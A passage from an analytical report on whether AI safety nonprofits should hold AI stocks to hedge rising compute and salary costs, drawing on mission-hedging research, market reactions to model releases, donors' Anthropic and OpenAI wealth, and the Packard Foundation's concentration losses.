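AI equity is the easiest of these hedges to buy and sell, but the least likely to pay the right amount. Suppose the nonprofit with 100 H100s tries to cover a 65-cent rise in hourly rents with shares that it expects to gain 30% whenever that happens. It needs about $1.9 million of shares to protect a compute budget of $1.49 million. If rents rise and the shares lose 30% instead, it is short by about $1.14 million, which is twice the shortfall with no hedge, while a lease for the same chips would have left no shortfall.

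For chips that a nonprofit already knows it will need to rent, a lease is the better hedge, and futures may become a useful second choice. Once the nonprofit has fixed that rent, it should exclude the cost when deciding how much AI equity to hold.

Neither contract covers W, the amount of computing that the research will need. A group may lease 100 H100s for a year and find after six months that it can't test the newest agents without 150 B200s. Its rent on the H100s was fixed, but its total bill still jumps because AI advanced faster than it expected. The leased H100s are little help with that increase, but AI stock might help if share prices rise when progress is unexpectedly fast.

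## Whether AI stocks track AI progress

AI stock can cover the higher costs that fast AI progress brings only if it rises when AI advances faster than expected. Most research on whether it does comes from people interested in mission hedging rather than in their own costs.

### Owning shares in the problem

The theory began with *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017) by Roth Tran, an economist at the US Federal Reserve. The paper models a foundation that invests its endowment and later spends the money on reducing a harmful activity, such as smoking. Before the foundation spends the money, a shock changes both the amount of smoking and the value of its shares. Roth Tran showed that if a dollar does more good when the problem is worse, and shares in the offending industry rise when the problem gets worse, the foundation should hold more of those shares than an ordinary investor would.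 She named this strategy mission hedging.

A dollar might do more good in bad times because damage grows faster than the activity that causes it. Losing the last patch of a species' habitat, for example, does far more harm than losing the first. Or each dollar might remove a fixed percentage of the problem. If a $1 million campaign persuades 1% of smokers to quit, it helps 100,000 people in a country with 10 million smokers and 120,000 in a country with 12 million.

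Write U for the value to the foundation of one more dollar, and r_j and r_k for the returns on two assets. Moving a dollar from asset k to asset j changes the expected value of the foundation's work by

E(U) × E(r_j − r_k) + Cov(U, r_j − r_k)

The first part compares expected returns. The covariance is positive if asset j tends to beat asset k when money is most useful. An anti-smoking foundation could therefore prefer tobacco shares even if it expected them to earn somewhat less than other shares.

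Roth Tran also considered reasons not to do this. Donors may object, the foundation's managers may dislike owning the shares, and buying them might help the industry grow. She found little evidence that ordinary holdings have much effect on companies. *When to diversify* cites an estimate that an extra dollar invested in an average listed American company makes it about three cents larger, with a smaller effect for the biggest companies. By that estimate, a nonprofit that bought $1.5 million of AI shares would enlarge the companies by $45,000 at most, and it could easily lose more than that in donations if a donor objected.

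The argument applies only to organizations with a narrow mission. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that it was "a specific strategy for specific foundations".

The researcher Hauke Hillebrandt extended it to AI in 2018, suggesting that donors worried about AI could buy shares in the technology companies developing it. He explained the idea with a climate foundation that has $1 million:

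| | Mild warming | Severe warming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from fossil-fuel shares | $10,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| Income from a diversified fund | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Years of healthy life that $1,000 buys | 10 | 100 | |
| Healthy years bought with the fossil-fuel income | 100 | 6,000 | 3,050 |
| Healthy years bought with the fund's income | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

The fossil-fuel shares earn less on average but do more good if money is ten times as useful in the bad case. If it were only twice as useful, the diversified fund would produce 750 healthy years and the fossil-fuel shares 650.

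Hillebrandt thought the strategy would suit AI best if the technology improved gradually, because donors would then have time to spend the gains. He also said that an AI company's share price reflects whether it will beat its competitors, rather than when better AI will arrive. If he was right, a donor could buy shares in all the competitors so that it doesn't matter who wins, but most of what moved each share price would then cancel out. That would leave little that could depend on timing, which is what a donor who fears fast progress needs to hedge against.

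### Urgent work and expensive work

Institutional Investor likened Roth Tran's strategy to the way company pension plans hedge their liabilities. The two are similar, but a pension plan hedges the amount it will have to pay, while a mission hedger is concerned with how much good its money will do.

A safety nonprofit can have only one of these reasons. If it has fixed its salaries and chip rents for three years, it has no costs to hedge, but it might still want extra money in an AI boom to study dangerous new models. Another nonprofit might have a contract to run the same tests every year for a fixed fee. Its work becomes no more urgent in a boom, but it has a cost to hedge if its researchers want raises.

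The urgency of safety work and the cost of research can cancel out as reasons to hold AI shares. *When to diversify* measures the benefit of mission hedging as a "mission-correlated return", which is the correlation between an investment's return and the good a dollar does, multiplied by the volatility of each. Suppose urgency has a volatility of 15%, AI shares have a volatility of 30%, and the correlation is 0.3. Urgency then adds 1.35 percentage points a year to the value of holding the shares. If the cost of research has the same volatility and the same correlation with the shares, it subtracts the same 1.35 points for a charity that cares only about its expected output. But for a cautious nonprofit with a risk aversion (γ) above 1, both are reasons to hold the shares.

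Either way, the shares have to move with AI progress, or at least with whatever makes the work urgent or expensive.

### Dickens's model

Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for charity, quantified the argument in 2022. He imagined donors with half their money in a few old holdings they want to sell, such as shares in a company one of them founded, and the other half in a well-diversified portfolio. They sell a little of the old holdings and must choose between buying more of the diversified portfolio and buying AI shares.

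Dickens tried two versions of the diversified portfolio. One contained stocks and bonds from around the world. The other, a factor portfolio, favored cheap shares and shares that had recently done well, and also followed market trends. These were his assumptions:

| | Expected return | Volatility | Correlation with AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old holding | 7% | 30% | 0.2 |
| Global stocks and bonds | 5% | 9% | 0.0 |
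| Factor portfolio | 9% | 13% | −0.1 |
| AI shares | 7% | 25% | Tested at several values |

Dickens also needed to know how unpredictable AI progress was. The volatility of yearly revenue in American industries suggested about 18% to 20%, yearly improvement on tests of AI models suggested 15%, and changes in forecasts of when general AI would arrive suggested only 4% to 9%. He considered the forecasts the most relevant measure but also the one with the least data.

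#### The correlations he found

Very few companies in 2022 worked mainly on AI, and those that did had short histories. Dickens therefore first tested whether an industry's shares generally rise when its revenue grows. Using data on 66 industries from 1973 to 2013, he found an average correlation of 0.21 between yearly revenue growth and stock returns. After he subtracted the growth and returns of the market as a whole, the correlation fell to 0.04. An industry's shares did better in years when its revenue grew quickly, but mostly because the whole economy was doing well.

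He then compared semiconductor shares with three measures of AI progress. The first was the improvement in models' test scores from 2008 to 2021. The other two were gains in performance that he predicted from the growth of large models from 2012 to 2021, using training compute for one and the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) for the other.

| Measure of AI progress | Semiconductor shares | S&P 500 | Semiconductor shares minus the S&P 500 |
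|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Training compute | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Number of parameters | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Dickens concluded that there was no reason to hedge with semiconductor shares, because the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, worked about as well. The last column makes this less clear, because it covers a portfolio that buys semiconductor shares and bets against the S&P 500. This removes much of what the two have in common, yet the portfolio's correlations are about as high as those of semiconductor shares alone.

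Ten yearly observations are too few to settle the matter, since a correlation of 0.52 then has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9. Dickens noticed that the S&P 500's correlation with test scores turned negative when he left out the years before 2012. He guessed that a carefully chosen basket of shares might reach a correlation of 0.4, and he put an 85% probability on no hedge with a reasonable return exceeding 0.5.

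#### Why the diversified portfolio usually won

For AI shares to beat global stocks and bonds in the model, their correlation with AI progress had to be fairly high:

| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation that AI shares need |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | No plausible correlation is enough |

Against the factor portfolio, AI shares lost even with optimistic assumptions.

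The main reason is that Dickens assumed the donors could borrow. A diversified portfolio is fairly safe, so they can borrow to buy more of it until their investment is as risky as a concentrated one. At 2% interest and a target volatility of 30%, he expected global stocks and bonds to return about 12% a year and the factor portfolio about 19%. The same calculation gives only about 8% for AI shares. A donor who chooses them gives up several percentage points of expected return a year in exchange for somewhat more money when AI advances quickly.

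Dickens contrasted this with a bakery that has a 10% profit margin and whose only cost is wheat. If the price of wheat rises by 5%, the bakery loses almost half its profit, so it badly needs a hedge. It can get one by buying wheat futures, which follow the price of wheat almost exactly. But a donor's money becomes only slightly more useful when AI progress is 5% faster, and no asset follows AI progress nearly as well.

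Dickens's conclusion can change if the donors can't borrow, as is normal for a small nonprofit. AI shares then usually beat a mix of global stocks and bonds, but largely because he assumed that the shares return 7% a year and the mix returns 5%. He pointed out that a fund holding stocks from every industry would probably earn about as much as AI shares, so this is mainly an argument for owning stocks in general.

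AI shares also look better if they beat the market. Even with AI progress at a volatility of 10% and a correlation of 0.2, they needed to beat the stock market by only one percentage point a year to be a better investment than global stocks and bonds, but by ten points to be better than the factor portfolio. However, a donor who expects AI shares to beat the market has a reason to buy them whether or not they work as a hedge. The case for hedging would be stronger if AI progress became much more volatile some years before AI transformed the world.

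Dickens thought it 70% likely that AI safety donors should not put their next dollar into mission hedging. He favored it more as a long-run goal. If donors could rearrange all their money at once and borrow freely, the best allocation in his model included AI shares worth between 5% and 24% of their wealth, alongside a much larger diversified portfolio. If they could borrow no more than one dollar for each dollar of their own, the best allocation included no AI shares.

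#### A model in which time runs out

All these results assume that a dollar becomes steadily more useful as AI advances. Dickens admitted he had little justification for this assumption. Very fast progress could make money less useful, because there might be too little time for any research to succeed. A donor who believed this would want to have more money if AI advanced slowly than if it advanced very fast.

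Dickens therefore tried a model in which donors' wealth grows until transformative AI arrives. Each dollar then has some chance of having solved the safety problem, with each additional dollar adding less than the one before. Faster progress gives investments less time to grow. He found no reasonable assumptions under which the next dollar should go into AI stocks. They came out ahead only when he gave them absurd properties, such as 300% volatility.

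The choice of investment matters more in this version because returns compound. Forecasts in 2022 put the median arrival of general AI about 22 years away. Over 22 years, a 12% return turns a dollar into about $12 on average, while an 8% return turns it into $5.40. Over four years, the figures are $1.57 and $1.36. So this objection to AI shares is much weaker for a nonprofit that plans to spend its reserve within a few years.

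### Surprises and trends

AI shares don't have to rise just because AI improves. Suppose investors expect an AI company to be worth $110 billion next year and want a 10% return for the risk of owning it. They will pay $100 billion for it today. If AI then improves exactly as they expected, they earn 10%, however impressive the new models are. The shares do unusually well only if the company turns out to be worth more than $110 billion, and they do badly if AI improves less than investors expected.

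*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. For each, it checks whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for general AI earlier or later in the surrounding weeks. The date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13, which shows how often a new model can disappoint. Some of these changes must have had other causes, and even those 13 releases seem to have been good news on other questions about AI. But a nonprofit would still be wrong to expect its AI shares to jump with every new model.

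Dickens correlated stock returns with yearly growth in AI performance, including growth that investors had foreseen. If they expected a good year, share prices would have risen before it began. The correlation between returns and unexpected progress could therefore be higher than the one he measured, although nobody has a long record of such surprises.

AI stock hedges a nonprofit's costs only if AI progress surprises the nonprofit and investors at the same time. If the nonprofit has already budgeted for a boom that the market didn't expect, its shares will make money but won't be offsetting an unexpected cost.

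### Evidence since 2022

Dickens's data stop before the current AI boom, and there appears to be no published update of his correlations for 2023 to 2026. The closest substitute measures AI use rather than AI capability. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) studied requests to more than 400 models from January 2024 to April 2026, made through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to AI companies. Each week they measured how closely every American stock had followed growth in AI use over the previous 13 weeks, and sorted the stocks by this measure into five groups of about 680.

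The shares most exposed to AI use beat the least exposed by an average of 0.6% a week. In the five days around a release by a leading developer, the gap was 1.7%, or 0.9% after adjusting for other known influences on stock returns. This is better evidence than Dickens had that some shares gain when AI advances.

However, the most exposed shares were not simply AI shares. Exposure was highest in retail, and the weekly gap hardly changed when Borri and colleagues controlled for the returns of AI and robotics funds. A nonprofit would also have had to rebuild its portfolio every week and bet against the least exposed companies to earn the whole gap. The gap still averaged 0.34% in weeks with no major release, so much of it had no direct link to a new model.

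Andrews and Farboodi looked at government bonds rather than shares. A share price can rise because investors expect higher profits or because they value future money differently, and the price alone doesn't show which. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the 30 releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, although in theory faster economic growth should raise interest rates. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward. A 20-year bond that pays everything at the end gains about 2% when its yield falls by 0.1 percentage points, so bondholders made money when AI progress looked faster.

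That doesn't yet make bonds a hedge for safety research. The result is statistically significant over about three weeks on either side of a release, but not over six weeks after correcting for the number of bonds tested. Andrews and Farboodi also cite Björkegren, who found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### When AI advanced and AI shares fell

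Two Chinese open-weight models show how good news about AI can be bad news for companies that sell it. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared price changes around both:

| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Index of semiconductor shares | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
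| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Zhipu AI | No figure | −35.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |

R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematical and scientific reasoning, and DeepSeek reported that the main training run behind it had cost only $5.6 million. If developers could build leading models that cheaply, they might need far fewer chips, so chip companies lost the most. K3 was also close to the best models of its time but was not especially cheap. In that case, the biggest losers were rival Chinese developers, such as Zhipu AI, that had little to sell besides their models.

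Taboga warns that these figures don't show how much of each fall the models caused. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 chip shares were already falling while the war between the United States and Iran was escalating. Still, a nonprofit that held equal amounts of Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would have lost about 4% both times. Holding all five would have avoided most of Nvidia's fall in 2025.

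The losses could matter less to a nonprofit hedging its costs than to a mission hedger. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output from R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. If a nonprofit could use either model, its experiments became cheaper as Nvidia's shares fell, as a cost hedger would want, although researchers' pay was no lower. A mission hedger who thought a cheap, freely available reasoning model made safety work more urgent would have had less money just when they wanted more.

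The effect on share prices also depends on the time period. Cheaper models led people to use AI more, so demand for AI chips did not decline in the eighteen months after R1.

Advances in AI can also lower the share prices of companies whose products AI might replace. Fortune (2026) reported that software shares fell sharply in February 2026 as investors worried that language models would take over those companies' business. The S&P 500 lost 1.6% on February 12 as investors sold shares in companies that seemed likely to lose from AI (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*). A nonprofit with a general technology fund could therefore own both companies that gain from AI and companies that AI threatens.

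Investors seem to tell these companies apart. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines trading around news about AI agents on February 24. Trading was about twice its usual level in both a group of older technology-service companies and a comparison group of software and infrastructure companies, but only some of the share prices fell sharply. A hedger has to predict which companies investors will favor.

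Share prices are noisy even when the news is about a company's own profits. The gap between reported and forecast earnings explains only about 5% of share-price movement on the day of the announcement, a correlation of about 0.22, according to Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves*. News about AI progress affects profits less directly, so a correlation well above 0.5 between AI shares and AI progress would be surprising, at least over short periods.

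### From AI progress to the nonprofit's bills

A nonprofit hedging its costs loses more of the correlation at the next step, because its costs don't follow AI progress exactly either. Salaries may take years to respond, and chip rents have moved against AI shares. Suppose the correlation between costs and AI progress is 0.5, which is probably generous, and nothing else connects costs to AI shares. For the invented nonprofit with a $10 million budget, the best holding would then be:

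| Correlation of AI shares with AI progress | Correlation of AI shares with costs | Best holding of AI equity | Cost variance it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | $500,000 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | $750,000 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | $1.25 million | 6% |

The earlier calculations for this nonprofit assumed a correlation of 0.3 between AI shares and its costs. If AI progress were the only link between them, and shares had a correlation of 0.2 with progress, the correlation between shares and costs could not reach 0.3 even if costs followed progress perfectly. If shares instead had a correlation of 0.5 with progress, costs would need a correlation of 0.6 with progress to reach 0.3.

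Job offers from AI companies that include stock become more valuable when share prices rise, even if lower interest rates caused the rise and AI hasn't improved. If nonprofits have to match much of that increase, AI shares could track their salary costs more closely than they track AI progress. This would help nonprofits pay for salaries but not for compute.

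## Donors whose wealth is already in AI companies

A nonprofit has less need to own AI shares if its donors already own them, because the donors may give more during an AI boom, when the nonprofit's costs also rise. Whether donations do rise depends on who funds AI safety and what those donors own.

### Who pays for AI safety

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of grantmakers from mid-2026, has these as the five largest this year:

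| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Wealthy clients it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Unclear |
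| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |

The list totals about $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of the figures are guesses, and the list includes some money twice because funders also give through one another.

Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, had $7.94 billion in assets in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. The couple also invested early in Anthropic. In early 2025 they moved that stake, now worth billions, to a nonprofit they have not named, so that they would not profit from it personally (*The New York Times*, quoted in Matrice Jacobine, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, 2026). It isn't public whether that nonprofit will fund safety research.

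Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was another of Anthropic's first investors. He has said that about half his giving doesn't go through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and that cryptocurrency prices also affect how much he can give. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 billion OpenAI foundation has other nonprofits on edge* points out that much of the OpenAI Foundation's roughly $130 billion valuation is a 26% stake in OpenAI rather than cash it can grant.

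Donors rich in AI equity supply about 16% of the money expected in 2026 if only Tallinn's fund and the OpenAI Foundation count, and over 70% if Coefficient is included. The range is wide because nobody outside Coefficient knows how much its donors' wealth now depends on AI.

### What the donors can sell

Until recently, much of this wealth was in private companies and hard to turn into grants. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that it had sold 1.127 billion of them to the public at $83 each. Most of the people who already owned shares still have to wait:

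| Holder | Holding | When they can sell |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | Reportedly $232 billion | 10% from the first day of trading, most of the rest by mid-May 2027 |
| Anthropic's seven founders | Have pledged $112 billion, at the $83 price | Some around mid-May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion | No timetable for grants yet |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | OpenAI had not listed as of September |

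The staff total comes from *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026), and the 10% allowance comes from *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Most of the other details come from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The waiting periods could end somewhat earlier, after Anthropic reports certain quarterly results.

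Anthropic matches shares that its employees pledge to charity, giving three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each one pledged by newer employees. About half of its staff take part. If an early employee has pledged 10,000 shares, charities get 40,000 with the match, worth about $3.5 million at the November 23 price of $87.64. Each $1 fall in the share price reduces the value of the gift by $40,000.

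The total also depends on the share price. TechCrunch estimated that the staff's pledges, the company's match and the Public Benefit Fund were worth $156 billion with the shares at about $95. Canelakes calculated that they were worth $144 billion at $87.64, so the value of planned giving fell by $12 billion in two trading days.

The Public Benefit Fund could be even more sensitive. It owns 5% of Anthropic, and the company's board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% from a baseline, reportedly the $83 offering price. If the shares rose 50% to $124.50 and the board added the 2%, the fund would more than double, from about $70 billion to $148 billion.

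### How much cover the gifts provide

A nonprofit whose donors hold their wealth in AI companies is already exposed to AI stock through the gifts it expects from them, so it should hold less AI equity in its endowment (Merton's substitution effect). Even a weak correlation between gifts and AI share prices can remove the reason to buy any.

Suppose that when AI shares gain 1%, a nonprofit's costs tend to rise by c% and its gifts by g%. If it plans to spend L and expects gifts of G, its budget is most predictable when it holds this much AI equity:

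c × L − g × G

The first part is the hedge it would want if its gifts had nothing to do with AI. The second part is what its donors already hold on its behalf. For the invented nonprofit with $10 million in planned costs, c is 0.15, which gave the $1.5 million holding in earlier sections. If it also expects $10 million in gifts, the answer is:

| Rise in gifts when AI shares gain 10% | AI equity the endowment should hold |
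|---|---|
| None | $1.5 million |
| 0.5% | $1 million |
| 1.5% | None |
| 5% | None, and it already has $3.5 million too much exposure |
| 10% | None, and it already has $8.5 million too much exposure |

If gifts rise by at least 1.5% when AI shares rise by 10%, a nonprofit's rising costs no longer give it a reason to hold AI stock. That is a twentieth of the sensitivity to the stock market that Lo and colleagues found in donations to American nonprofits.

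Gifts from Anthropic staff could match a nonprofit's salary costs fairly well, because a higher Anthropic share price raises both the value of the gifts and the stock offers that nonprofits compete with. Nvidia shares bought by the nonprofit would track those costs less closely. On November 23, the Nasdaq rose about 6% after Jensen Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive, while Anthropic's shares fell 1.4%, although one day is weak evidence.

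Coefficient's grants protect nonprofits against rising costs in another way. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It says it is giving more mainly because AI is advancing faster than it expected and because other donors may soon bring a lot of new money, which it wants organizations to be ready to use. It doesn't attribute the increase to its donors having become richer. It also encourages the groups it funds to ask for bigger compute budgets and higher salaries. If a nonprofit's main funder responds to AI progress by paying more for researchers and chips, that is better than a hedge, because the extra money depends on the nonprofit's actual costs and not on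 a share price.

However, Coefficient's largest grants often run for several years. Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, about twelve times as much per year as it spent in 2024. The research group Epoch AI is due to receive $68 million over three years. Between renewals, a grant like this is more like a bond than AI stock. If salaries jump six months after Redwood signs, the grant doesn't grow unless Coefficient agrees to add to it.

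### Todd's warning

Donors' AI wealth helps protect a nonprofit from rising costs in a boom, but it puts the nonprofit's funding at risk in a slump. In 2024 the writer Benjamin Todd warned that a crash in AI stocks could hurt AI safety as the 2022 cryptocurrency crash had hurt effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that provides much of the field's money. He noted that Nvidia's shares had fallen by 60% in 2022. He estimated a chance of about 15% that they would fall by more than 50% within a year, based on the volatility options traders expected at the time.

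Todd thought a crash could come even if AI kept improving, for example if companies' AI revenue failed to double in a year. Other shares and cryptocurrencies would probably be falling too, so donors' capital could halve. He expected a noticeable funding shortage, though a milder one than in 2023, after the exchange FTX collapsed. He also expected people who had warned about AI to look like alarmists, which would make it harder to pass laws and would hurt morale. A partial consolation was that a crash might mean dangerous AI was further away. Even so, about half of Todd's own shareholdings were in AI companies.

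In the invented example, if AI shares halve and gifts fall in proportion, the nonprofit loses $5 million of income while its costs tend to fall by only $750,000, leaving a gap of $4.25 million. A nonprofit in this position needs cash and bonds to cover the gap. If it had also put $3 million of its endowment into AI shares, it would lose another $1.5 million just when it needed its savings.

So far, funding has risen, the opposite of what Todd feared. Coefficient doubled its commitments in 2025 despite Nvidia's fall around the release of DeepSeek R1 that January. But the field hasn't yet been through a long slump in AI shares, and it could now lose more funding in one. The Next Web's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff have about $370 billion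 to give. Paying out 10% of that a year would come to $37 billion. Ransohoff thinks annual giving could approach $100 billion if company valuations doubled and donors paid out a larger share. If valuations halved and donors became more cautious, giving could fall by more than half.

### Why the gifts may not come

A nonprofit can't spend pledged money until it arrives. Anthropic's filing with regulators describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided who will receive the money or when. Many employees can't give away most of their shares before spring, and donors who put shares into a donor-advised fund (an account for future giving) don't have to pay out a minimum amount each year. A researcher with a competing job offer won't wait that long. But a delay of a few months is a reason to hold a cash reserve rather than AI shares.

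Much of the money will go to causes other than AI safety. In November, Anthropic pledged $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first recipients included a food bank and a winter shelter. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that charities that give cash to poor households are also preparing for a windfall, as are those that study the welfare of wild animals. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, but only about a quarter of that is likely to go to AI safety.

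Money in a donor-advised fund can go only to charities, and American charities may do only a limited amount of lobbying. So donors who become much richer may still be unable to give most of what they have set aside to a group that mainly lobbies for AI laws.

Some organizations may not want the money. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety signed a statement accusing the company of racing to build AI that improves itself (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) reports that other prominent people in the field have broken with Anthropic. Gifts can damage a group's credibility even if they never change its conclusions. In September, Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) treated such funding as a reason to doubt safety groups' independence.

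A nonprofit that gets none of this money could be worse off than if nobody got it, because other groups' windfalls can raise its costs without raising its income. Coefficient recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organization for alignment research, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. A group with a fixed government grant has to compete with both for researchers, as well as with OpenAI and Anthropic. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has said that government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep staff.

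### Tallinn's defense of holding AI shares

Critics often ask Tallinn why he invests in AI if he is worried about it. He has said his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that well-known founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors without him. He also says that he gives more when he is richer, and that his donations are needed more if AI advances faster.

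The last two reasons describe mission hedging by the donor. If Tallinn hedges well, the nonprofits he funds don't each need to hedge too. A donor is also better placed to hold the shares than a small nonprofit, because the donor can send the gains to whichever group's costs have risen most.

The first reason is more open to dispute. Some critics think Anthropic would have had a harder start in 2021 if safety-minded investors had refused to invest, partly because their support may have helped it recruit. Tallinn accepts that this criticism is fair if one judges the shared policy of investors like him rather than his decision alone. He also worried that investing would signal approval.

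He also concedes that shares in private companies are hard to sell, so his policy works badly if dangerous AI arrives very soon. His fund's recent grants are consistent with this difficulty in selling. Anthropic's value rose enormously between 2025 and 2026, but the fund planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026, about the same as the $35 million it gave in 2025. A nonprofit that relied on Tallinn's Anthropic stake to cover higher salaries this year would probably have been disappointed, although he may have given more elsewhere.

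### The case for selling and giving now

Before Anthropic listed, some people in AI safety urged shareholders in the leading AI companies to sell shares and donate most of what they planned to give. The people urging this expected the shares to do well but thought money donated later would buy much less.

Many safety donors hold the same few stocks, so they will all have more to give at the same time, and the best projects will already have funding. Opponents of AI regulation often own AI shares too, so a boom also gives them more money to lobby against safety laws. A gift made today can help an organization hire people who later train others. Coefficient similarly argues that money is worth more to organizations now than in two years, because they need time to grow.

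The cost argument for AI stock applies only when prices rise. If salaries and chip rents go up, the same project costs more, and a nonprofit might want to hedge against the increase. A donor's next dollar can also achieve less because the best projects already have funding and it goes to a weaker one, but this doesn't raise any nonprofit's costs.

Even then, a hedge doesn't help with price rises that people expected. Suppose a donor expects AI shares to return 25% a year and research costs to rise by 30% a year. After two years, $1 million of shares has become about $1.56 million, but research that cost $1 million now costs $1.69 million, so the donor can pay for about 8% less research than before. Giving the money now is better, and a nonprofit that receives it should generally hire or sign a chip lease rather than hold shares while research costs rise.

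Following this advice also gives a nonprofit more reason to hold some AI stock of its own. If a donor sells $10 million of Anthropic shares and gives the nonprofit the cash, it has a safe reserve but loses its shadow investment, the possible future gift that would have grown in a boom. It would need far less stock than the donor sold. The invented nonprofit would need $1.5 million, and buying much more would undo the diversification the donor intended.

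One objection to giving now is that donors will know more in a year about which projects work. Another is that money isn't the main limit, and Coefficient says its own is staff time. The call to give early looks fairly good in hindsight, because the expected large increase in funding has begun. But the case for giving early was stronger in 2025 than it is now that Coefficient alone is committing $1 billion a year.

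### Which organizations still need a hedge

An organization's main source of income largely determines whether it still has a cost reason to own AI equity:

| Main source of income | Does it rise in an AI boom? | Cost reason to hold AI equity |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from Anthropic's founders or staff, or from the OpenAI Foundation | Yes, probably strongly, though with delays | None |
| Renewable grants from Coefficient Giving | It has so far, but each grant is fixed until renewal | Little or none |
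| Grants from Tallinn's fund | Not clearly, while his shares are hard to sell | Perhaps a small one |
| Government grants or contracts | Not automatically | Yes |
| One irrevocable gift of cash | No | Yes |
| Donors with no AI wealth, because the group refuses AI money | Not much | Yes, but owning the shares may conflict with its reasons for refusing |

Most of the field's money is probably in the first two rows, where the premise fails. The premise holds best for an organization that must fund itself for years from a fixed sum. If the organization received that sum as AI shares, it already owns more of them than it needs and has to decide how quickly to sell.

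Groups that refuse AI money have a gap in their budgets when AI booms, but they are also the least able to fill it by holding AI stock. A group that turns down an Anthropic employee's donation to protect its independence would find it hard to explain why it owns Anthropic stock. Shares in chip makers might be easier to defend, except for a group that wants governments to restrict the sale of chips.

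## Packard and FTX, two funders tied to one asset

If AI shares collapse, a nonprofit that holds them to hedge its costs will lose savings, and it will be worse off unless its costs fall too. The collapses that hit the Packard Foundation in 2000–2002 and the FTX Future Fund in 2022 show what happens to a funder's work when one asset fails, though neither involved cost hedging.

### The Packard Foundation

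Before he died in 1996, Hewlett-Packard co-founder David Packard encouraged the David and Lucile Packard Foundation to keep its shares in the company. The trustees did, and in 1998 his estate gave the foundation $6.2 billion more of the stock. The only other company the foundation invested in was Agilent, a Hewlett-Packard spinoff. The foundation's assets fell from $13.1 billion in 1999 to $4.8 billion at the end of 2002, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cutting Its Losses* (2003).

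The Packard Foundation cut its grants budget by two-thirds, to $200 million for 2003, and laid off 60 of its 160 staff. It ended a nine-year program to improve science teaching at 30 tribal colleges and cut its support for arts organizations from $15 million in 2001 to $3.5 million. *Packard's Spending Cuts Cause Budget Woes for a Budget Expert*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, describes how the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research group, was preparing to lose most of a grant that covered 8% of its $7.9 million budget.

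Packard's grant payments fell much more slowly than its assets. It paid about $463 million in grants in 2001 and expected to pay $406 million in 2002, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Assets Sag* (2002). In 2003 it planned to pay out 8.6% of its assets, or about $400 million, because it honored every multi-year grant it had promised before the crash. The cuts therefore fell on work it hadn't yet committed to.

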